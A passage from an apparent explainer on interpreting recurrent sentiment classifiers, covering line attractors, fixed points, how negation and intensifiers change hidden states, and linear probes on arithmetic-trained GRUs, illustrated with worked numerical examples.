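One "Wonderful" brought the last-state probe close to chance on the treebank, presumably because the probe then classified nearly everything as positive. This fits the idea of a local estimate. The IMDB results fit it less well, because a purely local estimate should flip at a single strong word however long the review, and on IMDB it took ten. Some of the difference may come from the probes, which Donnelly and Roegiest fitted separately for each dataset.

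### A map of the states

A curve reduces each state to one number. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks*, also show how the whole state moves. They trained an LSTM with 100 units directly on IMDB labels, so it has its own sentiment readout. Its accuracy was 85 percent, below the 88.5 percent that Maheswaranathan and colleagues got from a bag-of-words model, so the curves come from a fairly ordinary network.

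For each of 100 reviews, the tool computes the readout, which Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf call the expected prediction, after every word. It then places all the states on a flat map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Each review becomes a path across the map, coloured from pink for negative to blue for positive. The states appear to form a continuous band between the two extremes.

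The tool also measures the distance between successive states, ‖h_t - h_{t-1}‖, and labels the words where it exceeds a threshold. These jumps don't always appear in the curve, because the readout's logit changes by w·(h_t - h_{t-1}), so a state can move a long way parallel to the readout's boundary without changing the prediction. But Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf found that large jumps often pushed the prediction further towards one class, and that the words involved were usually common in reviews of that class.

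In one typical positive review, the prediction starts out neutral, turns clearly positive at "powerful", and makes further large jumps at "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating". In a typical negative review, the prediction is negative almost from the start. Another positive review contains so many negative words that the prediction alternates between the classes and settles on positive only near the end.

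In one negative review, the prediction is positive for the first few words and jumps to a highly positive value at the name of an actress, Kristy Swanson, although the reviewer has not yet praised anything. The prediction later turns negative and ends up correct. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf treat the jump as an undesired bias. It is an error if the curve is supposed to rate the opinion expressed so far. It might be reasonable as a forecast of the whole review's sentiment if reviews that mention her tend to be positive. One could check this by counting the positive and negative reviews that mention her in the training set.

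The prediction can also reverse wrongly. In another negative review, it is mostly negative through the first half, then an actor's name appears and the reviewer turns to a different film, described in warmer words. The text ends with "academy award winner", and the network classifies the review as positive. Both this curve and the one for Chada's restaurant review follow praise regardless of what is being praised, although the other network learned from unlabelled text and this one from labels.

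The t-SNE map does not preserve distances faithfully, so it needs to be read with care. On the path of the Kristy Swanson review, one pink line looks like a large jump, but the measured distance is larger for a blue line elsewhere on the path. The examples are a small selection from 100 reviews, so they show that reversals happen but not how common they are.

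## Why does the curve rise and fall as it does?

For a network trained on sentiment labels, the curve is close to a running count. Positive words push the hidden state one way along a line, negative words push it the other way, and neutral words leave it roughly where it was. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reached this conclusion by analyzing their simple RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and update gate RNNs (which have a single gate). Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

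### The states lie near a line

They first ran 1,000 test reviews through the LSTM and collected all its hidden states. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews varied along many more directions, so this concentration in a few directions comes from training and not just from the text.

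In a plot of the top two directions, the state started near the middle and moved in small steps towards one end or the other, depending on the review's sentiment. This looked like a line attractor, a line of nearly stable states. A state off the line quickly returns to it, but a state on the line stays where it is until an input pushes it along, so its position can store a number.

A flat cloud of states doesn't prove that the network stores anything, because the states would also lie near a line if every word pushed them along the same direction and the network immediately forgot each push. To test for storage, we need to see what happens to a state when no new word arrives.

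### Finding the states that stay put

A fixed point is a state h* that the network leaves unchanged when the input vector is all zeros, so h* = F(h*, 0). No real word has that vector, but the average word vector is very close to it, and using the average instead didn't change the results.

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited and fed it only zeros, it almost stopped moving within a few steps. To locate the resting places, they minimised

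q(h) = (1/N) ‖h - F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of entries in the state. The search adjusts the state h and leaves the network's weights alone. They ran it from many starting states and kept the results with q below 10⁻⁸, about 500 for each network. The method comes from Sussillo and Barak, who, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) recounts, used it on networks trained for simpler tasks such as storing bits and generating sine waves.

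These points are only approximately fixed. A q of 10⁻⁸ means that a typical entry changes by 0.0001 per step. Even if the entry always drifted in the same direction, it would move by less than 0.02 over a 175-word review, on a scale from -1 to 1.

The points lay along a single curve, and its main direction lined up with the readout's weight vector w. Without that alignment, the network could keep a perfect count that never affected its output, because the logit w·h + b doesn't change when the state moves at right angles to w.

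### What one word does

Close to a fixed point, a linear formula can stand in for the complicated function F. Write Δh_t for the state's displacement from the fixed point. Then, approximately,

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t-1} + J_inp x_t

The matrix J_rec describes how small changes in the old state affect the new state. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the new state per unit change in entry j of the old state. J_inp does the same for changes in the input. Both matrices depend on the fixed point chosen.

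In a linear system the effects of different words simply add up, so we can follow one word by itself. After k further steps, what remains of the word x is

(J_rec)^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

The sum runs over the modes of J_rec, which are patterns of activity that the matrix only rescales. The right eigenvector r_a is the pattern, a direction in which the state moves. The eigenvalue λ_a is the factor by which the pattern grows or shrinks at each step. The left eigenvector ℓ_a is a set of weights that measures how much of a word's initial push goes into the pattern.

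A toy network with two entries shows why we need both kinds of eigenvector. Let J_rec have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). One mode has λ = 1 and r = (1, 0), so the line runs along the first entry. Its left eigenvector is (1, 1). Suppose a word pushes the state by (0, 1), at right angles to the line. The next states are (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125), approaching (1, 0). The push ends up entirely on the line, and its final size there is its dot product with the left eigenvector, (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 1. A readout of the first entry alone would show no change at the word and a rise over the next few words.

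Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined the trained networks' slowest mode, whose λ was close to 1. They chose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words by their weights in a bag-of-words model and computed ℓ·J_inp x for each. The positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and the neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points far more closely than random vectors did. So a word like "delicious" moves the state along the line to a neighbouring fixed point.

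To get from the state to the curve, we multiply by the readout weights. The word's contribution to the logit after k steps is

Σ_a λ_a^k (w·r_a) (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

If one mode with λ near 1 dominates, each word adds an almost permanent amount, and the logit is the sum of those amounts, as in a bag-of-words model. Calling this a "count" is slightly loose, because a strong word adds more than a weak one.

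### How long a word lasts

The eigenvalue determines the memory of a mode. Setting λ^k equal to e^(-k/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1/|ln λ|

which is the number of words after which 37 percent of an effect remains. Small differences in λ matter a great deal:

| λ | τ in words | Left after 10 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 90% | 17% |
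| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |

The Yelp LSTM's three long-lasting directions are modes like those in the last two rows. Only the slowest could preserve most of the information from the start of an average-length review until its end.

Faster modes still shape the curve. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the extra weight of recent words in their GRU to two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 words. When they removed these modes, the extra weight shrank or disappeared. Suppose that "awesome" adds 0.6 to the logit through a slow mode with λ = 0.999 and 0.3 through each of the two faster ones. The logit rises by 1.2 at that word, but the increase shrinks to 0.84 after ten neutral words and 0.59 after fifty, so the curve falls even though the reviewer has written nothing negative.

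Words at the start of a review also cause larger steps than the same words in the middle. This is because the GRU's initial state, which it learned in training, lay far from the line, in a region where the network responds more strongly to both positive and negative words. Removing the relevant part of the initial state lowered test accuracy only slightly, by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

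### How much does the count explain?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear formula by predicting each next state from the true current one, and the error was typically about 10 percent of the state's length. When they ran the formula for many steps on its own output, the errors built up, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The formula therefore approximates the network well locally but can't replace it. A linear model they trained from scratch came within about 3 percent of the LSTM's accuracy, so the linearised LSTM's lower accuracy doesn't show that the task needs more than linear accumulation.

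In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out a second difficulty, that it is often unclear which fixed point to use for a given state. They train the network together with a small helper network that picks the fixed point and a linear model that has to follow whole trajectories. On a memory task, the linear model could run through entire trials with much less error than the standard method made in single steps. But the joint training changes the network, so the method can't explain an already trained one. They tested the method on two artificial tasks and on recordings from a monkey's motor system, not on sentiment.

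In the 2019 study, the bag-of-words model was more accurate than every recurrent network on IMDB, but that result didn't hold up in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's 2020 follow-up. There, an LSTM reached 91.59 percent and bag of words 89.47, while the other three designs were within 0.2 points of bag of words. The earlier ranking suggests that the 2019 networks gained nothing overall from word order, though this probably had more to do with how they were trained than with any limit on recurrent networks.

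They also shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews. A model that only counted words and had a perfect memory would give the same answers, but the accuracy of their GRU fell by about four percentage points, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model. So counting accounts for most of the network's accuracy, and the rest depends on word order, including the effect of modifier words such as "not".

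According to a conference reviewer of the 2019 paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the time constants and the linearisation error also vary from point to point along the line. The same word could therefore move the curve by different amounts depending on how positive the review already looks. Unlike the other eleven combinations of network design and review collection, the simple RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

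### A running total or the local sentiment?

The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in their language model seemed to follow the local sentiment instead of a running total. A single formula can produce both kinds of curve. Let each word have a value v_t, and let

s_t = λ s_{t-1} + v_t

Suppose a text has ten words of praise worth +1 each, then ten neutral words, then five words of complaint worth -1 each. With λ = 0.999, the total ends at +4.8, because the praise still outweighs the complaints. With λ = 0.9, it ends at about -2.7, because most of the praise has faded.

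The two training tasks plausibly favour different values of λ. A classifier that answers only after the last word needs information from the whole review, while predicting the next character depends more on the mood of the current sentence. The formula describes this difference only roughly, since Radford and colleagues did not search their network for fixed points, and a gated unit can hold a value for a long time and then drop it suddenly. Still, a fall from positive to negative can mean two things. In a network that accumulates sentiment, the complaints have outweighed all the earlier praise, whereas in one that tracks local sentiment, they may only be more recent.

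### More than two classes

A line can store one number, which is enough for two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied what happens with more than two. They started with an invented language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word, and labelled each text with the class whose word occurred most often. With three classes, the states filled a flat triangle with one corner for each class, and each evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner.

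The triangle has two dimensions rather than three because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the network only needs to track the differences between scores. In general, N classes need N - 1 numbers, and the states form a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The pattern held for up to ten classes in the invented language. It also appeared with real news articles, where "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner.

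In a network trained on five-star Yelp ratings, two dimensions held more than 98 percent of the variance, rather than the four expected for five classes. The two dimensions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity. A single "horrible" moved the state in a different direction from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A probe that measures only sentiment, as a single number, would miss the intensity.

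Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from the training texts alone. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and measured how many dimensions it takes to describe the table of counts. For the star ratings, it was also two. When a text could carry several labels, the network had to track each label separately, so two emotion labels gave a square instead of a line. A strong penalty on the network's weights could flatten any of these shapes further.

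The account fits less well for short commands. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" into seven types. The rule predicts six dimensions, but they often found fewer, and the number depended on the size of the network. They also found three to five isolated stable points rather than a continuous surface of fixed points, along with saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. One GRU had only three stable points, so it can't have had a separate one for each of the seven types. The fit may be poorer because a five-word request ends before the network has to store anything for long.

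### Is it really a line?

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still cites the line attractor as the way sentiment classifiers work. The most direct later check is *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023), in which Cotler, Tai and colleagues trained 20 networks on IMDB, half of them on only half the training data, and then trained one larger network to imitate all 20. The imitator had a line attractor in every setting they examined. The attractor was long and thin when imitating the networks trained on more data, and shorter and fatter when imitating the others. This supports the account, although they searched for fixed points in the imitator, not the 20 originals. Sussillo was also an author of both this study and the first one.

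In theory, an exact line attractor should almost never occur, because it needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and nearly any change to the weights, even a tiny one, destroys it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-unit example in which the line collapses to a single stable point, or to two stable points with a saddle between them. But it also proves that, under fairly general conditions, a slow path remains close to where the line was. The state still moves quickly onto this path and then slowly along it. Over a 175-word review, the slow path and a true line could give almost identical curves. On a much longer text, the count would drift towards one of the remaining stable points, regardless of the words.

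Finding fixed points along a curve is not enough to show that a network accumulates a total over many steps. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes an image classifier that has such a curve but only one fixed point at a time. That fixed point moves from step to step and the state follows about one step behind, so the state's position on the curve shows where the fixed point has just been, not an accumulated total. In the sentiment networks, all 500 or so fixed points exist at once under the same zero input, so where the state comes to rest depends on the words that came before.

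## What happens at "not", and why can a sentiment probe miss it?

A running count of positive and negative words misreads "This movie is not awesome", because "awesome" adds to the total whatever comes before it. To see how a recurrent network avoids this mistake, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave their GRU, trained on Yelp reviews, three short texts:

- "This movie is awesome. I like it."
- "This movie is extremely awesome. I definitely like it."
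- "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it."

The GRU handled all three correctly. "Extremely" and "definitely" strengthened the positive prediction, and the negated review came out negative. The hidden state is the only way information about "not" can reach the step where the GRU reads "awesome", so "not" must have changed it. That change was found in directions that hardly affect the readout but alter how the next words contribute to the prediction. A sentiment curve can therefore stay nearly flat at "not" and move only at "awesome".

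### A language in which "not" lasts four words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo worked out the mechanism in their artificial language, where "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the next four. They trained networks on random texts of 50 words, with the correct running total as the target after every word. A trained GRU stored the total as a position on a line attractor, as the sentiment networks do. "Good" and "bad" moved the state along the line. "Extremely" pushed it off the line for one word and "not" for four, matching how long each modifier was in force.

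The flat readout at "not" is expected, because training penalised any change before a word with a value arrived. The more informative finding is that "not" has a different effect when the network's state is off the line.

The explanation lies in J_inp, the matrix that converts a small change in the input into a change in the state. The immediate effect of a word x on the logit is approximately

w·J_inp(h) x

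where h is the state just before the word. If J_inp were the same at every state, "awesome" would always add the same amount. But J_inp varies with h, so a modifier word can change the effect of the next word by moving the state to a place where J_inp is different. In the artificial language, the formula's values averaged about 92 percent of the network's actual ones.

A made-up simple recurrent network with three entries shows how "not" can reverse a valence word's effect. Entries A and B both receive a small input v from the valence word, and the readout computes 2A - B - 2C. A small input changes an entry by the input times the slope of tanh, which is 1 near zero, so the logit normally changes by 2v - v = v. Suppose "not" leaves behind a state that adds 2 to A's input at the next word. The slope of tanh at 2 is only 0.07, so A hardly responds to v, and the logit changes by 0.14v - v =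 -0.86v. Adding 2 also raises A itself, but entry C cancels that rise in the readout because it receives the same added 2, gets no input from valence words, and has a readout weight of -2.

In the trained GRU, "extremely" activated a mode that died out almost at once, while "not" activated a pair of modes that oscillate as they decay. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed that pair from the state after "not", the negation no longer affected a later "bad".

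### The waiting negation

A model with two numbers reproduces the main behaviour. Let s be the sentiment total and m the strength of a waiting negation. "Not" sets m to 1 and leaves s alone. Every other word, with value v, changes the total to

s' = s + (1 - 2m)v

and then multiplies m by 0.7. With v = -1 for "bad" and v = 0 for "the", the model gives these results:

| Phrase | m when "bad" arrives | Change in s at "bad" |
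|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | -1 |
| not bad | 1 | +1 |
| not the bad | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| not the the bad | 0.49 | about 0 |
| not the the the bad | 0.34 | -0.3 |

All of these numbers are invented, including the 0.7. In this example, the states after "This movie is" and "This movie is not" have the same s and differ only in m, so a probe that reads s gives the same value for both. To detect the pending negation, we would need a second probe, trained to predict whether a negation is active. Its curve would jump at "not" and then fade.

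A probe for the sentiment so far should ignore m, but a forecast of the verdict shouldn't. If the coming words have an average value of μ, the waiting negation changes the expected final total by

-2μ(m + 0.7m + 0.49m + ...) = -6.7μm

With μ = 0.1, "not" lowers the expected total by 0.67. The change is proportional to m, so a linear probe can capture it by giving m a negative weight. If positive and negative words are equally likely to follow, μ is 0 and "not" doesn't change the expected total.

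Real reviewers don't choose their words that evenly. Negation is more common in negative reviews, and negated praise such as "not good" is especially common there. The output of a good forecasting probe should therefore fall at "not". The output of the network's own readout is less likely to fall there, because the readout was trained on the ends of reviews, and few reviews end between a negation and its adjective.

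### Finding modifiers in real reviews

The Yelp GRU's training data didn't label modifier words, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. Starting from a point on the line, they fed in each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much J_inp changed. A small share of words caused much larger changes than the rest, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "worst", "poisoning", "two" and "zero". Number words make sense on Yelp, where "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposite ratings. The cutoff for calling a word a modifier was arbitrary, though they report that the results didn't depend much on it.

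They then measured what each modifier does to 200 valence words, the 100 most positive and 100 most negative in a bag-of-words model. For each valence word x, they computed

w·[J_inp(h_mod) - J_inp(h*)] x

where h* is the point on the line and h_mod is the state after the modifier. This is the amount that the modifier adds to the word's usual effect. They call the full list of 200 values the modifier's barcode. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" did the reverse.

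The states after all the modifier words lay close to a plane. Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of their variance, with words like "not" and "never" in one part of the plane and words like "extremely" and "very" in another. The plots that revealed the line attractor do not show these movements, because they display only the two directions in which the states vary most overall.

When blank tokens followed a modifier, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 steps. The average time constants were 2.6 tokens along one direction of the plane and 4.3 along the other. At those rates, about 21 and 39 percent of the deflection remains after four tokens, and 2 and 10 percent after ten. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude at one point that a modifier's effect lasts for "tens of tokens", which seems too long given these figures, but they later describe it as lasting "a few words", which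 fits better.

The claim that modifiers don't change the readout needs qualifying. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo constructed the plane to be perpendicular to the line attractor, so it can't contain any movement along the line. The 96.2 percent therefore doesn't measure how little "not" moves the sentiment curve. "Not" probably pushes the state along the line as well, since it is itself evidence of a negative review. A real curve may then dip at "not" even if the readout gives no weight to the waiting negation. One way to distinguish the dip from the waiting negation is to compare different next words. The dip comes before the next word, so it is the same whether that word is "awesome" or "awful", while the waiting negation changes the two words' effects in opposite directions.

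The best evidence that the network uses these directions comes from removing them. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace, here defined by three directions. The three short reviews then produced nearly the same curve, although the network still counted valence words normally. Accuracy on the test set fell by roughly four points, to about the level for shuffled reviews. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

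### A probe for negation

The second probe has a close precedent in research on grammar. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, studied an LSTM trained to predict the next word. Tracking negation can help such a network, because English allows "He didn't buy any books" but not "He did buy any books". They collected sentences from Google Books in which "any", or a related word such as "anything", depended on a negation. They then used each sentence's grammatical structure to mark the negation's scope, the stretch of words it applies to.

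A logistic regression used the LSTM's hidden state after each word to assign one of five labels: before the negation, the negation, inside its scope, the "any" word, or after the scope. It was right 89.7 percent of the time. The same kind of classifier reached 72.5 percent with word vectors added together without regard to order. The end of the scope was the hardest part to detect. The LSTM probe labelled 15 percent of the words after the scope as inside it, compared with 5 percent of the words before the negation.

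The probe also handled some long scopes. In "I don't think I'm going to come to you for reassurance anymore", it correctly labelled all ten tokens between the negation and "anymore" as inside the scope. In the Yelp GRU, most of the deflection would have faded by then. The two networks had different tasks, and a sentiment classifier may gain little from retaining a negation for that long. A probe can also detect a trace too weak to affect the network's behaviour. Every sentence in the study contained a negation, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how often it would give false alarms in ordinary text.

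Transformers can also represent a negation internally and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one on only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts. But adding the negation shifted the relative scores in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of cases. By the fourth layer, a linear classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the state at the negated word. They traced many of the errors to later layers that promote words associated with the negated concept.

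### How much accuracy comes from modifiers?

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested their account by adding modifiers to a bag-of-words model. In the simplest version, each of 400 modifier words has a strength α and a time constant τ. A later word with the usual weight β then contributes

β(1 + Σ α e^(-d/τ))

where the sum runs over the modifiers that came before it and d is the distance to each one. The two-number model has essentially this form, with "not" as its only modifier. A more flexible version lets modifiers act through separate word weights, so that "zero" can affect "stars" without affecting "awful" in the same way. They also tried treating the start and end of a review as modifiers. These are the test accuracies:

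| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end effects | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers that rescale the usual weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, start and end effects, and separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Simple RNN | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

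On Yelp, the fullest version closes about 90 percent of the gap between bag of words and the GRU. Some of that gain may come from the extra weights, several for every word in the vocabulary. The version that only rescales the usual weights is more convincing because it adds only 800 numbers, two for each modifier, and still closes about half the gap.

On IMDB, the fullest version beats the GRU by more than a point but closes only about 60 percent of the gap to the LSTM. Modifiers and position therefore don't account for everything the LSTM learned from those reviews.

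The simple RNN fails at negation. Its response to "awesome" was almost the same with or without "not" in front, it had no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling the words hardly affected its accuracy. Unlike the GRU, it stores no negation at "not" to apply to later words, so a flat curve there would mean something different in the two networks. The difference appears at "awesome", where the simple RNN's curve rises as if "not" were absent. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect the problem is training rather than design, and the three-entry example above shows that a simple RNN can in principle reverse a word's effect. The LSTM and the update gate RNN both handled modifiers, and the LSTM's modifier subspace and barcodes closely resembled the GRU's.

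### Is "not bad" good?

The two-number model makes "not bad" exactly as positive as "good", but English speakers don't use it that way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained networks don't treat it that way either. They trained recurrent networks on the labelled phrases of the Stanford treebank and drew each phrase's final state as a row of coloured bars, one for each of its 60 entries. Intensifiers such as "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened a few entries. Negation reversed some others, although the pattern was less clear.

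They also placed the phrases on a t-SNE map. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Clauses showed a similar asymmetry. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the state towards the negative region, but a sentence that began with "I hate" stayed very negative even when a concession followed.

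A map of a few phrases is weak evidence, but it can be consistent with the barcode of "not" in the Yelp GRU. The barcode shows only how much "not" changes a word's contribution, and for negative words that change is strongly positive. If "awful" usually contributes -3 and "not" adds 2, "not awful" still contributes -1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that their results agree with earlier linguistic work, which found that negation is better described as adding a shift than as multiplying by a negative number.

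Some networks completely reverse the sentiment of negated negative words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* tracks the sentiment reading at "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" through the layers of GPT-2 small. The reading is negative in the first layer and positive by the tenth. Measured the same way, the reading at the negated word flipped in 96 percent of 27 test examples.

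Li and colleagues compared states mostly after complete phrases, when the network had already combined "not" with the word it modifies. Their pictures therefore show the result of negation but not the state after "not" and before that word. They also used phrase labels, so their networks were trained directly to rate short phrases like "not good", unlike a network trained only on whole reviews.

### Making the curve move at "not"

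A network that reads from right to left has already read the negated word when it reaches "not". In "It's not an interesting movie", its prediction can rise at "interesting" and then fall at "not". In a left-to-right network, the same negation may appear as an unusual change in the prediction at "interesting".

Qian and colleagues used this order in one of their LSTMs and trained the prediction to shift at negators. They gave each negator its own matrix T, which the network learned during training, and added this penalty to the loss whenever a negator appeared:

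max(0, D(p_t, softmax(T p_prev)) - M)

Here p_prev and p_t are the vectors of class probabilities before and after the negator. D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and M is the difference allowed without penalty. Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities. The penalty pushes the new prediction towards the transformed version of the old one.

A matrix can shift positive and negative words by different amounts. In an invented example, the probabilities are listed as (negative, positive), and T has the rows (0, 2) and (0.4, 0). Multiplying by T and applying a softmax changes the positive probability from 0.9 for "interesting" to 0.15 for "not interesting", and from 0.1 for "bad" to 0.54 for "not bad", which is close to neutral.

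Qian and colleagues also tested a bidirectional version on sentences from film reviews. An ordinary bidirectional LSTM correctly classified 72.0 percent of the sentences that contained a negator. Their full set of penalties raised this to 78.5 percent, but without the negation penalty it was 74.2 percent, so negation seems to have been a weakness of the ordinary network. When they compared phrases with and without a negator, they found that the sentiment of strongly positive and strongly negative phrases always shifted, while neutral phrases such as "not here" stayed neutral.

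Like the smoothness of these curves, a movement at "not" comes partly from the researchers' rule, so it can't show how an ordinary LSTM handles negation. The negation penalty also compares only neighbouring positions, and Qian and colleagues deliberately did not model how far a negation reaches.

### Extra weight at the start and end

The GRU can also change a word's effect when the text contains no modifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that its initial state, which lies off the line attractor, has a barcode much like that of "extremely" and lies partly in the same modifier plane. The network therefore starts every review roughly as if it had just read an intensifier. If this effect fades at the same rate as those of other modifiers, it lasts for about the first ten words.

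The extra weight of words at the end comes instead from the faster modes, whose contributions haven't faded yet when the review ends. Since both effects change the shape of the curve, a larger jump at the second word than at the eightieth doesn't necessarily mean a stronger opinion. It is safer to compare jumps at similar positions.

Neither effect matters much to the GRU's final accuracy. Removing the emphasis at the start lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points on training reviews and 0.17 on test reviews, while removing a random plane from the initial state had no effect. Removing the emphasis at the end lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on training reviews but only 0.05 on test reviews, which suggests that some of this emphasis fits the training reviews rather than reviews in general.

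Adding start and end effects to the bag-of-words model raised Yelp accuracy by 0.8 points, but by only 0.23 points if the model already had modifiers with separate weights. The two additions seem to capture some of the same information.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a similar emphasis on both ends of a sequence in Falcon Mamba 7B, a newer language model that also carries a recurrent state. The model recalls items from the beginning and end best. The task was recall rather than sentiment, so the cause may be different.

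## Can a series of probe readings reveal which procedure the network follows?

In arithmetic, a minus sign in front of a bracket works much like "not" in a review, reversing the effect of what follows until the bracket closes. Researchers can write down complete procedures for working out a sum and compare each one with the network's states.

Hupkes and colleagues did this with GRUs that had only 15 entries in their hidden state. The sums use whole numbers from -10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation. The network reads one number, sign or bracket at a time, so a sum of nine numbers takes 33 steps. It trained on 3,000 sums of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the loss depended only on its answer after the last symbol. Most of the 20 GRUs also handled lengths outside the training set, with errors that grew slowly as the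 sums got longer. The simple recurrent networks did not learn a general solution. The probe results come from the best GRU.

### Two ways to work out a sum

The recursive procedure works out the value of each bracketed expression before using it. At an opening bracket, it saves the current value and the pending operator on a stack, where the last item in is the first out, and starts again from 0. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the saved value with the bracket's result.

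The cumulative procedure adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, depending on whether the current mode is plus or minus. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

For (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), the two procedures hold these values after each symbol:

| Symbol | ( | 5 | - | ( | ( | 2 | - | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
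|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive value | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 6 | -1 | -1 |
| Cumulative value | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Cumulative mode | + | + | - | - | - | - | + | + | - | - | - | - | + |

After reading "3", the recursive procedure has computed 2 - 3 = -1 and still has the 5 on its stack. The cumulative procedure has computed 5 - 2 + 3 = 6, because the two minus signs in front of the 3 cancel. Both procedures give -1 for the full expression.

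A simple formula connects the two values. Let C be the cumulative value now, C₀ its value when the current bracket opened, and s the sign (1 or -1) that applies to the bracket as a whole. Then

recursive value = s(C - C₀)

After "3" this gives -1 × (6 - 5) = -1. So the procedures differ mainly in what they have to remember. The recursive one needs earlier numbers, while the cumulative one needs only earlier signs.

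### Which series do the states match?

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to recover the recursive values from the GRU's states and another to recover the cumulative values. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between the probe's curve and its target was 0.95 for the cumulative probe and 0.52 for the recursive probe. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for about 90 percent of the variation for the cumulative probe and 27 percent for the recursive probe.

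A third probe predicted the mode, which the recursive procedure does not use, as Hupkes and colleagues point out. The probe's accuracy was between 0.98 and 1.0 on sums of up to five numbers and 0.93 on sums of nine.

Over a random mix of sums, the recursive probe would probably get a fair score even on a network that followed the cumulative procedure exactly, so the 0.52 doesn't mean that the network half follows the recursive procedure. The two target series always agree at the start and the end, and in some sums they agree throughout. In the example above, they agree at 5 of the 13 symbols, and their correlation is -0.08. In (((3 - 1) - 4) - 2), where all the brackets open at the beginning, they are identical.

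Hupkes (2020) notes in the doctoral thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that it is hard to tell whether a successful probe found a value in the state or computed it. Comparing two probes instead of reporting one helps with this problem. Both probes here are linear and use the same states, so any general power of the probe should help both.

But one series may be harder for a linear probe to read than the other. Suppose a state stored s, C and C₀ in three separate entries. A linear probe could read the cumulative value directly, but it generally couldn't recover the recursive value, because that requires multiplying by s. The low recursive score is therefore evidence that the network doesn't hold the recursive value in a form a linear probe can read, but the network may still hold the information needed to compute it.

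If the numbers are drawn evenly from -10 to 10, the cumulative value is also the best forecast of the final answer, because each number still to come averages zero whichever sign it gets. We therefore can't tell from a good match with the cumulative value whether the network is tracking the total or forecasting the answer.

### Smooth curves

The cumulative value should change only at numbers, which are 4 of the 13 symbols in the example, and stay constant at brackets and operators. The probe's curve instead changed at every symbol, gradually rather than in steps.

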